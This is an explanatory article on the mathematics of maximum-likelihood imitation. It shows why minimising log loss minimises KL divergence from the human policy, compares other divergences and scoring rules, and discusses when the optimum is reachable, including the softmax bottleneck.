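# What maximum-likelihood imitation optimises: KL divergence from the human policy and the uniqueness of the optimum

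## What is maximum-likelihood imitation?

Maximum-likelihood imitation trains a model to act as people do. An optimiser adjusts the model to give the highest probability it can to a record of what people did in many situations. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to define good behaviour in advance. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that demonstrating a task such as robotic grasping is simple, while designing a reward that would produce the same behaviour can be hard. Language models also start from this method. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the varied techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the result of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

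### Contexts, actions and policies

A context is all the information the model has when it acts, and an action is what it does next. For a language model, the context is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a self-driving car, the context might be the current camera image and the action might be the steering wheel's angle.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each context. We write q(a | x) for the probability that policy q assigns to action a in context x. For each x, these probabilities sum to 1. A policy is deterministic if it puts all of its probability on a single action in each context. Human policies are rarely deterministic.

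The human policy, p(a | x), is the conditional distribution of human actions given the context, in the population and situations that produced the data. It usually isn't the policy of any one person. If 70% of people in some context choose A, it may be that 70% of them would always choose A, or that each of them chooses A 70% of the time. A record with one choice per person fits both cases equally well. If people's choices depended on information that the record leaves out, the resulting variation also appears in p as chance. The human policy describes what people do, whether or not they do it well, so p includes typos, bad advice and false beliefs at the rate at which people put them into the data. Foster and colleagues likewise allow the demonstrator's policy to be any policy, including a suboptimal one.

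The context distribution d(x) is how often context x occurs in the human data. In a large collection of text, some sentence openings occur millions of times, while most possible strings of twenty words never occur.

The imitator is the model that developers train to reproduce the human policy. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are mainly the weights on the connections, and θ denotes one complete setting of them. Each setting produces one policy, q_θ, and the set of policies that some setting can produce is the model class. Training can only select a policy from this class. A crude language model that uses only the previous word has a small class, because every policy in it ignores the rest of the text. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, has a vastly larger one.

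### Likelihood, and why it becomes a sum of logarithms

The likelihood of a setting θ is the probability that q_θ gives to all the recorded actions together, each in the context where it occurred. For n recorded pairs of context and action, that is a product:

L(θ) = q_θ(a₁ | x₁) × q_θ(a₂ | x₂) × … × q_θ(aₙ | xₙ)

Multiplying probabilities across separate people or documents relies on the usual assumption that they are independent. Multiplying within a single document doesn't require this assumption, because the probability of a text is always the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* to represent any distribution over sequences as a chain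 of next-token distributions.

For example, suppose that in a context with two possible actions, people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and that a record of ten choices contains seven As and three Bs. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 assigns this record a likelihood of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 assigns it 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or about 0.0005. The first likelihood is between four and five times the second, and no other split between A and B gives these ten choices a higher likelihood than 0.7 and 0.3.

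With more data the product soon becomes unmanageable. If a model gives each token of a thousand-token text a probability of 0.1, the text as a whole gets 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while the smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is around 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. A computer would round the likelihood to zero. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln L(θ) = ln q_θ(a₁ | x₁) + ln q_θ(a₂ | x₂) + … + ln q_θ(aₙ | xₙ)

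The thousand-token text now scores about −2,303, an ordinary number. The setting with the highest likelihood also has the highest log-likelihood, because the logarithm of a number goes up whenever the number does. A second practical advantage of the sum is that each recorded action contributes one term, so an optimiser can use a small random batch of the data to estimate which way to move the parameters, without going through the whole record before every step.

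### Log loss, entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Log loss is minus the average log-probability that the imitator gives to the recorded actions:

log loss = −(1/n) × [ln q_θ(a₁ | x₁) + … + ln q_θ(aₙ | xₙ)]

Because of the minus sign, lower values are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and we record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We do the same for every other target token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token would add 0.69 to the total before averaging; at 0.05 it would add 3.00. Only a model that gave every recorded token a probability of 1 would have a log loss of zero. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats. Logarithms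 to base 2 give the same quantity in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Some of the loss comes from the people and not from the model. Entropy measures how unpredictable human actions are in a given context, as the average log loss of a predictor that knows the human policy exactly:

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a | x) ln p(a | x)

where Σₐ means a sum over all the possible actions. In the 70/30 context, A has a log loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and comes up 70% of the time, and B has a log loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.204 and comes up 30% of the time. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. It would be zero if everyone chose the same action, and with two actions it can go no higher than ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the value for an even split.

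Cross-entropy is the expected log loss of a model whose policy may differ from the human one. The weights are still the human frequencies, but the logarithms are of the model's probabilities:

H(p, q) = −Σₐ p(a | x) ln q(a | x)

For the model that gives A 90% and B 10%, this comes to 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765 nats. Nine tenths of that comes from B, which the model gives too little probability. When there are many contexts, the model's cross-entropy is the average of this quantity over them, with each context x weighted by its frequency d(x).

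KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951, is the extra expected log loss that comes from predicting with q when people act according to p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a | x) ln [p(a | x) / q(a | x)]

The 90/10 model has a divergence of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 nats, which is the difference between its cross-entropy of 0.765 and the entropy of 0.611. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping p and q in this example gives 0.116 nats. Imitation uses KL(human ‖ imitator), with the human policy first, averaged over the context distribution. With enough data, maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising this average, which is called the expected KL divergence.

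Here are three models of the 70/30 context side by side, with the record of seven As and three Bs for the likelihood:

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Likelihood of the ten choices | Log loss (nats) | KL divergence from the human policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.0022 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.0010 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.0005 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

In the last two rows, the coin has a lower log loss than the 90/10 model, even though the model has the right favourite and always betting on it would win 70% of the time, against 50% for the coin. This is because log loss scores every probability, not just the top guess, and heavily penalises confidence that the data do not support.

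Language model results are often reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options, so a fair coin has a perplexity of 2. The 90/10 model has a perplexity of 2.15, while a perfect imitator in the same context would have a perplexity of 1.84. Raschka notes that the "log-perplexity" OpenAI published for its base models in November 2026 is the cross-entropy loss.

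### Behaviour cloning, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Researchers in robotics, language modelling and chatbot training arrived at this procedure under different names. The fields differ in what they treat as contexts and actions, and in where the record comes from.

In robotics, maximum-likelihood imitation is called behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues trace its use in autonomous driving back to work by Dean Pomerleau in 1988, and later applications range from helicopter flight to video games. The data are trajectories, which alternate between contexts and actions. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of each action, which depends on the policy, and the probability of each new context given what came before, which depends on the physics of the road or the robot arm. The context probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters θ, so after taking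 logarithms they add only a constant, which the optimiser can ignore. It then only has to maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions. This is why Foster and colleagues can treat behaviour cloning with log loss as maximum-likelihood estimation of whole trajectories, even though training scores one action at a time.

The name "behaviour cloning" also covers other losses. The most basic one counts the recorded actions that the policy fails to match. In the 70/30 context, the best policy under that loss always chooses A, so it never imitates the 30% of people who choose B. Under log loss, the same policy would be the worst possible, because it gives B a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a probability density replaces the probability. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, minimising the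 log loss is the same as minimising the squared error of that guess, so much ordinary regression on human demonstrations is also maximum-likelihood imitation.

Language-model pretraining is the case of maximum-likelihood imitation with the most data, billions to trillions of tokens. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, even if they didn't intend it as a demonstration. The context is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are trivial, because the new context is the old one with the chosen token appended. Rohatgi and colleagues formalise this and conclude that next-token prediction with log loss is a special case of behaviour cloning.

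In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, developers continue to train the pretrained model on prompts paired with responses they want it to imitate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective as minus the expected log-probability of the response given the prompt, and they too note its similarity to behaviour cloning. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for example, the prompt is a problem and the response is an expert's solution. The probability of the solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the problem and the solution up to that point, and the loss is minus the sum of the logarithms of those token probabilities. The loss does not include terms for the problem's own tokens.

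This stage can use far less data. Jiang and colleagues cite one project that used only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. They also report that the step-by-step reasoning used as demonstrations for smaller models typically comes from larger models rather than people. The formulas still hold in that case, but p is then the larger model's policy, so a small divergence from it is evidence of resemblance to people only to the extent that the larger model resembles them.

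Developers then use reinforcement learning to further train the models they deploy, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as the second stage of training. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's own outputs instead of the probability of recorded ones. Today's deployed models are therefore no longer at the optimum of the imitation objective, even where developers penalise moving too far from the imitator.

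## Why does maximising log-likelihood minimise KL divergence from the human policy?

As the number of recorded human actions grows, a model's average log-likelihood converges to −(H + D), where H is the entropy of the human policy and D is the expected KL divergence of the model from that policy. H is the same for every model, so maximising this limit minimises D.

### The derivation

Fix one setting of the parameters, θ, and draw n pairs of context and action independently from the human data. The average log-likelihood is

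(1/n) × [ln q_θ(a₁ | x₁) + … + ln q_θ(aₙ | xₙ)]

Every term is a random number, because chance decided which context came up and what the person did there. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches the expected value of a single draw. Context x comes up with probability d(x), and a person in that context takes action a with probability p(a | x), so the limit is

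Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) ln q_θ(a | x)

The rest is algebra. For any action that people take, ln q = ln p − ln(p/q). Substituting this splits the sum into two parts:

Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) ln p(a | x) − Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) ln [p(a | x) / q_θ(a | x)]

The first term is the negative entropy of the human policy, averaged over contexts, and doesn't depend on θ. The second term, which is subtracted, is the expected KL divergence. The value of θ that maximises expected log-likelihood therefore also minimises expected KL divergence.

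The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this derivation for a single distribution without contexts. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses the same identity for behaviour cloning, and *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) uses it for robots that act on camera images.

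The lecture notes also prove that KL divergence is never negative. The function −ln is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of −ln(q/p) is at least −ln of the average of q/p. The average of q/p, weighted by p, is the total probability that the model puts on actions people take. This is at most 1, so its −ln is at least zero. Because −ln is strictly convex, the divergence can be zero only if q/p is the same for every action, which makes the two distributions equal. So no policy can have a higher expected log-likelihood than the human policy.

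In the 70/30 context from the previous section, the 50/50 model has a divergence of 0.082 nats and the 90/10 model has a divergence of 0.154 nats. The 50/50 model's expected log-likelihood is higher by the same difference, 0.072 nats per choice.

That lead is reliable only with enough data. The 90/10 model gets the higher likelihood whenever more than about 73% of the recorded choices are As. This happens by chance in about 22% of records of 100 choices, and in fewer than one in a billion records of 10,000 choices.

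The divergence is also the average amount per choice by which the human policy's log-likelihood exceeds the model's. If exactly 70% of n recorded choices are A, the human policy's likelihood is e^(n × 0.154) times that of the 90/10 model. This factor is 4.6 for ten choices and about 5 × 10⁶⁶ for a thousand.

### Sequences of actions

People usually act many times in a row, and each action affects the next context. Write w(x₂ | x₁, a₁) for the probability that the environment produces context x₂ after action a₁ in context x₁. When people act, a sequence of T steps has the probability

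P_p = w(x₁) × p(a₁ | x₁) × w(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × p(a₂ | x₂) × … × p(a_T | x_T)

When the imitator acts, the probability P_q has the same form with q in place of p. The divergence depends on the ratio of the two, in which the environment's factors cancel:

P_p / P_q = [p(a₁ | x₁) / q(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [p(a_T | x_T) / q(a_T | x_T)]

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over human sequences gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

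KL(P_p ‖ P_q) = the sum over steps t of the average of KL(p ‖ q) at xₜ, with xₜ drawn from human sequences

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this cancellation to show that behaviour cloning with log loss minimises the sequence-level divergence, as long as the imitator acts in the same environment as the people did.

For example, suppose people make two choices in a row, each between A and B. On the first, people choose A 70% of the time and the model gives A 90%, a divergence of 0.154 nats. After A, people split 70/30 again and the model matches them, so the divergence is zero. After B, people split evenly but the model gives 90/10, a divergence of 0.511 nats. People choose A first 70% of the time and B first 30% of the time, so the sequence-level divergence is 0.154 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.307 nats. Calculating the divergence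 directly from the probabilities of the four possible sequences (AA, AB, BA and BB) gives the same figure.

The sequence-level divergence is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length. A language model with an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token has a divergence of 50 nats over a thousand tokens. Papers normally report the loss per token. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which trains next-token predictors on particle-physics data, attributes this to sequences differing in length.

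Most measures of difference don't split up this neatly. For total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, Ke and colleagues prove only an upper bound, and it averages over the contexts the imitator visits.

### Which contexts count

The expected KL divergence is an average over d(x), the distribution of contexts that people meet. In the two-choice example, people choose B 30% of the time, so the error after B has weight 0.3 and adds 0.153 nats. The imitator chooses B only 10% of the time, so the same error would add 0.051 nats if we weighted it by the imitator's own visits.

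Here the human weighting is the stricter of the two, but it is more lenient in contexts that people rarely enter and the imitator enters often. Suppose one in 100,000 contexts in a set of driving recordings shows a car partly off the road. A very bad policy there, with a divergence of 5 nats, adds only 0.00005 nats to the average. If the recordings contain no such context, the policy there doesn't affect the objective. Yet an imitator with a slight steering error could spend much of its time off the road.

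One response is to change the weights on contexts. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the imitator acts, an expert labels each context it reached with the action they would have taken, and the imitator trains on those labels. Ghasemipour and colleagues write the objective as the same KL divergence, averaged over contexts that earlier versions of the imitator visited. This requires an expert who can label new contexts during training. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call this online imitation, in contrast to offline imitation from a fixed record. Language-model pretraining is offline, since nobody can ask millions of writers how they would continue the model's drafts.

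Weighting by the imitator's contexts can also miss a serious error. Ke and colleagues describe a racing car that leaves the track immediately and then does exactly what the expert would do in its position. Its average divergence is close to zero because nearly all of its contexts are off the track, where it matches the expert. Under the human weighting, the initial swerve would count heavily because it happened in a context that the expert often encounters.

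### What changes with a finite record

The derivation assumed unlimited data. On a finite record, a similar identity holds exactly:

log loss on the record = entropy of the record + expected KL(record ‖ imitator)

Here the frequencies in the record replace the human probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines the goal of language-model training as minimising the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the empirical distribution of the corpus. If eight of ten people happen to choose A, the best fit to the record is 80/20, which is 0.028 nats from the true 70/30. More choices in the same context would shrink this error.

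However, most thousand-word contexts occur only once in the record, so the record's distribution gives the token that follows a probability of 1. A flexible enough model can approach this distribution by memorising the record. Suppose the 70/30 context occurs once, with A as the choice, and the model learns to give A a probability of 0.999. Its log loss on that record is 0.001 nats, but its divergence from the human policy is 1.46 nats, more than nine times that of the 90/10 model. Log loss also keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the recorded token. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) contrasts it with a margin loss, under which training stops pushing the likelihoods apart once the recorded token leads by a set amount.

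The result about the human population carries over only if the record is a representative sample of that population, its parts are independent enough for averages to converge, and the optimiser finds parameters close to the best ones.

The harder condition is that the average log-likelihood must be close to its expected value for every setting θ that training might choose, not just for one. The law of large numbers applies to a setting chosen before seeing the data, but training chooses θ because it fits those data. The condition is more plausible when the record is large relative to the flexibility of the model class, or when the training method steers away from settings that merely memorise. Log loss makes such guarantees harder to prove because it is unbounded, so one action with a predicted probability near zero can dominate the average. Foster and colleagues state their finite-sample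 guarantee in Hellinger distance partly for this reason.

*MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an ideal case with unlimited data, unlimited model capacity and a perfect optimiser, in which maximum likelihood brings the model as close to the human distribution as we like. Real training can be checked with held-out data. Because these data play no part in choosing θ, the law of large numbers applies to them directly. On new choices in the 70/30 context, the memorising model would have an average log loss of 2.07 nats, the sum of the entropy (0.611) and the divergence (1.46).

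### Why the human policy comes first

Reversing the order gives KL(imitator ‖ human), usually called the reverse KL divergence. For the 90/10 model it is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116 nats

compared with 0.154 in the forward direction. For the 50/50 model it is 0.087 instead of 0.082. The gaps are small here because both models give substantial probability to both actions. At the extremes they are infinite. A policy that always chooses A has an infinite forward divergence, because people sometimes choose B, but a reverse divergence of only 0.357. Now add a third action, C, that nobody ever chooses. A model that gives C 5% and divides the rest 70/30 has a forward divergence of just 0.051 nats and an infinite reverse divergence.

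Maximum likelihood penalises a model much more heavily for ruling out something people do than for doing something people never do. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is one reason text sampled from language models can drift away from anything a person would write.

Demonstrations alone can't replace the forward divergence with the reverse one. To see why, split the reverse divergence in a single context into two sums:

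KL(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q(a | x) ln q(a | x) − Σₐ q(a | x) ln p(a | x)

The developer can compute the first sum from the model. The second requires ln p(a | x), the human log-probability of each action the model might take, and a demonstration shows which action a person took but not how probable it was. In the reverse direction this unknown logarithm is multiplied by q_θ, so it affects which parameters are best, whereas in the forward direction it appears only in the human entropy, which doesn't depend on θ, so the developer can ignore it when choosing θ.

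We could estimate the missing human probabilities by counting in a context that thousands of people have faced, but not after an opening that occurs only once. Sequences also make reverse KL harder to estimate, because its chain rule averages over sequences the imitator generates, and these may lead to contexts missing from the record.

Methods that use the reverse direction therefore rely on extra information. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies a student model that learns from a teacher model. Even in the paper's offline settings, where the teacher generates all the sequences, the teacher also reveals the probability of each action in them, which a language model can easily do but a human writer can't. Ke and colleagues instead assume an expert who answers queries in contexts that the learner visits.

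Zhang and colleagues use only human text, so they have to approximate the reverse cross-entropy. Their substitute gives extra weight to recorded tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and they mix it with ordinary log loss. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models this way on three kinds of English text, and human judges preferred samples from these models to samples from models trained by maximum likelihood alone. The advantage mostly disappeared once the researchers carefully tuned a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens.

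### Imitation methods as f-divergences

Forward and reverse KL both belong to a family called f-divergences:

D_f(p, q) = Σₐ q(a) f(p(a) / q(a))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f correspond to different imitation methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describes many adversarial imitation methods as one framework that varies only in its divergence.

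In these methods, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) are two examples. The table lists each divergence, with u = p/q, and its value for two models of the 70/30 context.

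| Divergence | f(u) | Imitation method | 90/10 model | 50/50 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u ln u | Behaviour cloning | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| Reverse KL | −ln u | AIRL | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2) | GAIL | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Total variation | ½ × \|u − 1\| | DAgger, through an upper bound | 0.200 | 0.200 |

All four are zero only when the imitator matches the human policy, so they share an optimum whenever the model class contains that policy. But they rank imperfect models differently. Total variation, for instance, is the same for both models in the table.

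Behaviour cloning also differs from GAIL and AIRL in comparing only actions within human contexts. GAIL and AIRL compare the joint distribution of contexts and actions, which requires letting the imitator act. Ghasemipour and colleagues investigated which difference explains why adversarial methods often beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are scarce. They built a version of AIRL that uses forward KL on the joint distribution. By the chain rule, its objective is the behaviour-cloning objective plus a term for the mismatch in contexts. From experiments on simulated control tasks, they concluded that matching the contexts contributed most to the advantage, more than the direction of the divergence.

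Forward KL is the only f-divergence by which a developer can rank models by averaging a loss over recorded human actions. For the average to rank models by a divergence, it has to equal that divergence plus a constant that is the same for every model. The divergences that allow this are Bregman divergences, which measure the gap at p between a convex function and its tangent at q. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove that KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence. Ke and colleagues likewise call it the only one in their framework that we can actually measure, although demonstrations only let us calculate the difference in KL between two models, because the human entropy is unknown.

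### Which other losses have the same optimum

Many losses outside the f-divergences have the human policy as their optimum. Statisticians call a loss or score strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected value. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) discusses three examples: log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score. The Brier score is the squared error between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The spherical score is the predicted probability of the action taken, divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of predicted probabilities.

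The next table gives expected losses in the 70/30 context. Lower is better, and the spherical loss is 1 minus the score.

| Loss | 70/30 | 50/50 | 90/10 | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Brier | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Spherical | 0.238 | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| 1 minus the probability of the action taken | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
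| 0-1 loss of the top guess | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The 70/30 policy is optimal under each of the strictly proper losses, but they rank other policies differently. The 50/50 policy scores better than 90/10 under log loss and worse under the spherical score, and the two tie under the Brier score. Minimising two losses with the same optimum can therefore lead to different policies when the learner can't match the human policy.

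A small KL divergence keeps many other divergences small. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) shows that KL is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the divergences of a broad family of smooth, proper and convex losses. The reverse doesn't hold. A policy that always chooses A adds only 0.18 to the expected Brier loss, but its KL divergence is infinite.

Log loss is also the only strictly proper loss that is local, meaning that it depends only on the model's probability for the observed action. Jiao and colleagues cite a 1972 theorem by Fischer that proves this for three or more possible actions. Locality matters for text because scoring a whole document with the Brier score would require a sum over every possible document. Shao and colleagues avoid this by scoring one token at a time. They report that simply replacing log loss with the Brier or spherical score could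 substantially improve generation, including in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All three losses have the same ideal optimum, so the gains must come from finite data, limited models or the optimiser's path.

Squared error on the action itself is a different loss from the Brier score. If a model predicts a single steering angle, squared error is lowest when it predicts the average human angle, and that prediction doesn't show how human choices vary around the average.

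The last two rows of the table have different optima. Under 0-1 loss, every policy that gives A the highest probability does equally well. The loss in the row above it is linear in the model's probabilities, so its optimum puts all the probability on the most common action, and the 90/10 model scores better than the human policy. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes this plain-probability loss as recently popular for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' substitute for reverse cross-entropy has the same gradient, so it also moves the model towards the most common action.

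*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) connects log loss and plain-probability loss through the family (1 − q^α)/α, where q is the policy's probability of the recorded token. The loss approaches log loss as α approaches 0 and equals plain-probability loss at α = 1. Between those values, minimising the expected loss makes q proportional to p^(1/(1−α)), where p is the human probability of the token. At α = ½, the best policy in the 70/30 context is about 84/16, which is sharper than the human policy.

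Sharpening can help when the goal is correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five benchmarks after fine-tuning on mathematics with the plain-probability loss, and 22.7% with log loss. The two losses performed about equally on medical reasoning, and log loss did better on unfamiliar text puzzles, where the model had little useful knowledge to sharpen. These benchmarks measure accuracy, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has moved closer to the human policy.

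Label smoothing, a common adjustment to log loss, moves the optimum in the opposite direction. It mixes the recorded action with a small share spread evenly over all possible actions. Shao and colleagues give the resulting target. With a 10% share, it turns 70/30 into 68/32. Errors in the record can have the same effect. Sriraman and colleagues model an expert whose policy is mixed with noise. If 10% of the recorded choices were coin flips, ordinary log loss would also lead to 68/32. When the noise is known, they apply the same noise to the model's policy before computing the likelihood, which makes the clean 70/30 policy the optimum again.

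## When can the divergence reach zero?

The expected KL divergence is zero when the imitator gives every action its human probability in almost every context that people meet. Such an imitator exists only if the model class contains the human policy, and training can reach it only if a finite setting of the parameters produces it. Even with zero divergence, an imitator may not act as any one person would if the record leaves out information that people acted on or mixes many people's actions.

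### Gibbs' inequality

Gibbs' inequality holds for any two distributions p and q over the same actions:

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 0, with equality only if p and q are the same

The previous section used the convexity of −ln to prove that the divergence in any one context is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies match there. The expected divergence adds up these terms over contexts, weighted by d(x), and a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero. To reach zero, the imitator must therefore match people exactly even in a context that occurs once in a billion. With continuous contexts, such as camera images, each image may have probability zero, and the policies may differ on any set of images whose total probability is zero, which is why the condition says "almost every" context. Contexts that never occur don't constrain the policy, which matters for uniqueness.

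The inequality also applies to a finite training text. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) use it to show that a language model's log loss on that text reaches its minimum, the entropy of the text, only if the model reproduces the observed next-token frequencies in every context.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measured how close real models come to those frequencies, using Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. For 20% of the sampled contexts, the model was within a total variation distance of 0.0056 of the frequencies, almost a perfect match. In a long tail of other contexts, the two differed widely. Izzo sampled contexts of many lengths and frequencies because a plain random sample would have consisted almost entirely of contexts that occur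 once, where matching the frequencies just means memorising the next token.

### The class must contain the human policy

A problem is realisable if the model class contains the human policy; otherwise the class is misspecified. For example, suppose a tiny language has two equally common phrases, "bread and butter" and "north and south". A model that uses only the previous word can't distinguish the two phrases after "and". Its best policy gives "butter" and "south" 50% each, which leaves a divergence of ln 2 = 0.693 nats in both contexts. More data wouldn't reduce it, but a model that used the last two words could reach zero.

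Rohatgi and colleagues give practical examples of this problem. A robot's policy may depend only on the current state, even though the demonstrator's choices depended on the whole history. A small model may learn from a much more powerful one. Any language model has limited capacity to represent a distribution as complex as all the text on the internet.

Realisability matters because it lets data alone bring the imitator to the human policy. Suppose the class has N policies, one of which is the human policy, and the record has n independent sequences. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood policy satisfies

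squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

Here the squared Hellinger distance is the sum, over all sequences, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2. With a million policies, 10,000 sequences and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.0037. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of sequences grows, and it doesn't get worse as they get longer. Without realisability this guarantee fails, and which policy to choose becomes a separate question.

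Nobody knows the human policy, so nobody can check directly whether a transformer's class contains it. A rough count suggests that it doesn't. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten million contexts already involve about a trillion next-token probabilities. If those probabilities were unrelated, a model with a trillion parameters could barely store them, and the training text of a large model has far more than ten million contexts. Human text is learnable because its contexts have a lot in common, so a model can come close to the human policy with far fewer numbers. But nothing suggests that these similarities are regular enough for a model to match the policy exactly.

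Some contexts also take more capacity to store than others. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses an output layer that stores the next-token distributions of many contexts, each with k equally likely tokens. The number of contexts it can store is proportional to its parameter count divided by k, so a context with ten plausible continuations takes about ten times as much capacity as a context with one.

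### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, identified a limit on the class that applies however large the rest of the network is. A language model turns the context x into a list of d numbers, h(x), where d is the width of the output layer. The output layer has its own list of d numbers, w(a), for each token a. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides them by their total, Z(x), so that they become probabilities:

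ln q(a | x) = h(x) · w(a) − ln Z(x)

A policy's log-probabilities form a matrix with one row for each context and one column for each token. The model's logit matrix is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Subtracting ln Z(x) shifts every entry in a row by the same amount, which adds at most 1 to the rank, so the model's log-probability matrix has rank at most d + 1. If the matrix of human log-probabilities has a higher rank, no setting of the parameters matches it.

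For example, suppose people choose among three tokens like this:

| Context | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The logarithms of these probabilities form a matrix of rank 3, so a model of width 1, which is limited to rank 2, can't match them. We can also show this directly. With d = 1, each context has a single number h and each token a single number w, so ln(q(B)/q(C)) = h × (w_B − w_C). In the first context, A is more likely than the others, so h can't be zero, and B and C are equally likely, so w_B = w_C. But then the model makes B and C equally likely in every context, which is wrong for the second and third. A width of 2 is enough, because the three tokens' vectors can point 120 degrees apart, and a context vector that points the same way as one token's vector favours that token over the other two.

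When Yang and colleagues wrote, widths were in the hundreds and vocabularies could have around 100,000 tokens. They hypothesised that the human matrix has a high rank because the next word depends on the context in many subtle ways, but acknowledged that this is hard to prove without access to the true distribution. They averaged the outputs of several softmaxes, which removes the rank limit, and lowered the best perplexities on two standard benchmarks by up to 3.6 points. Most language models still use a single softmax, and although they are wider now, their widths are still well below their vocabulary sizes.

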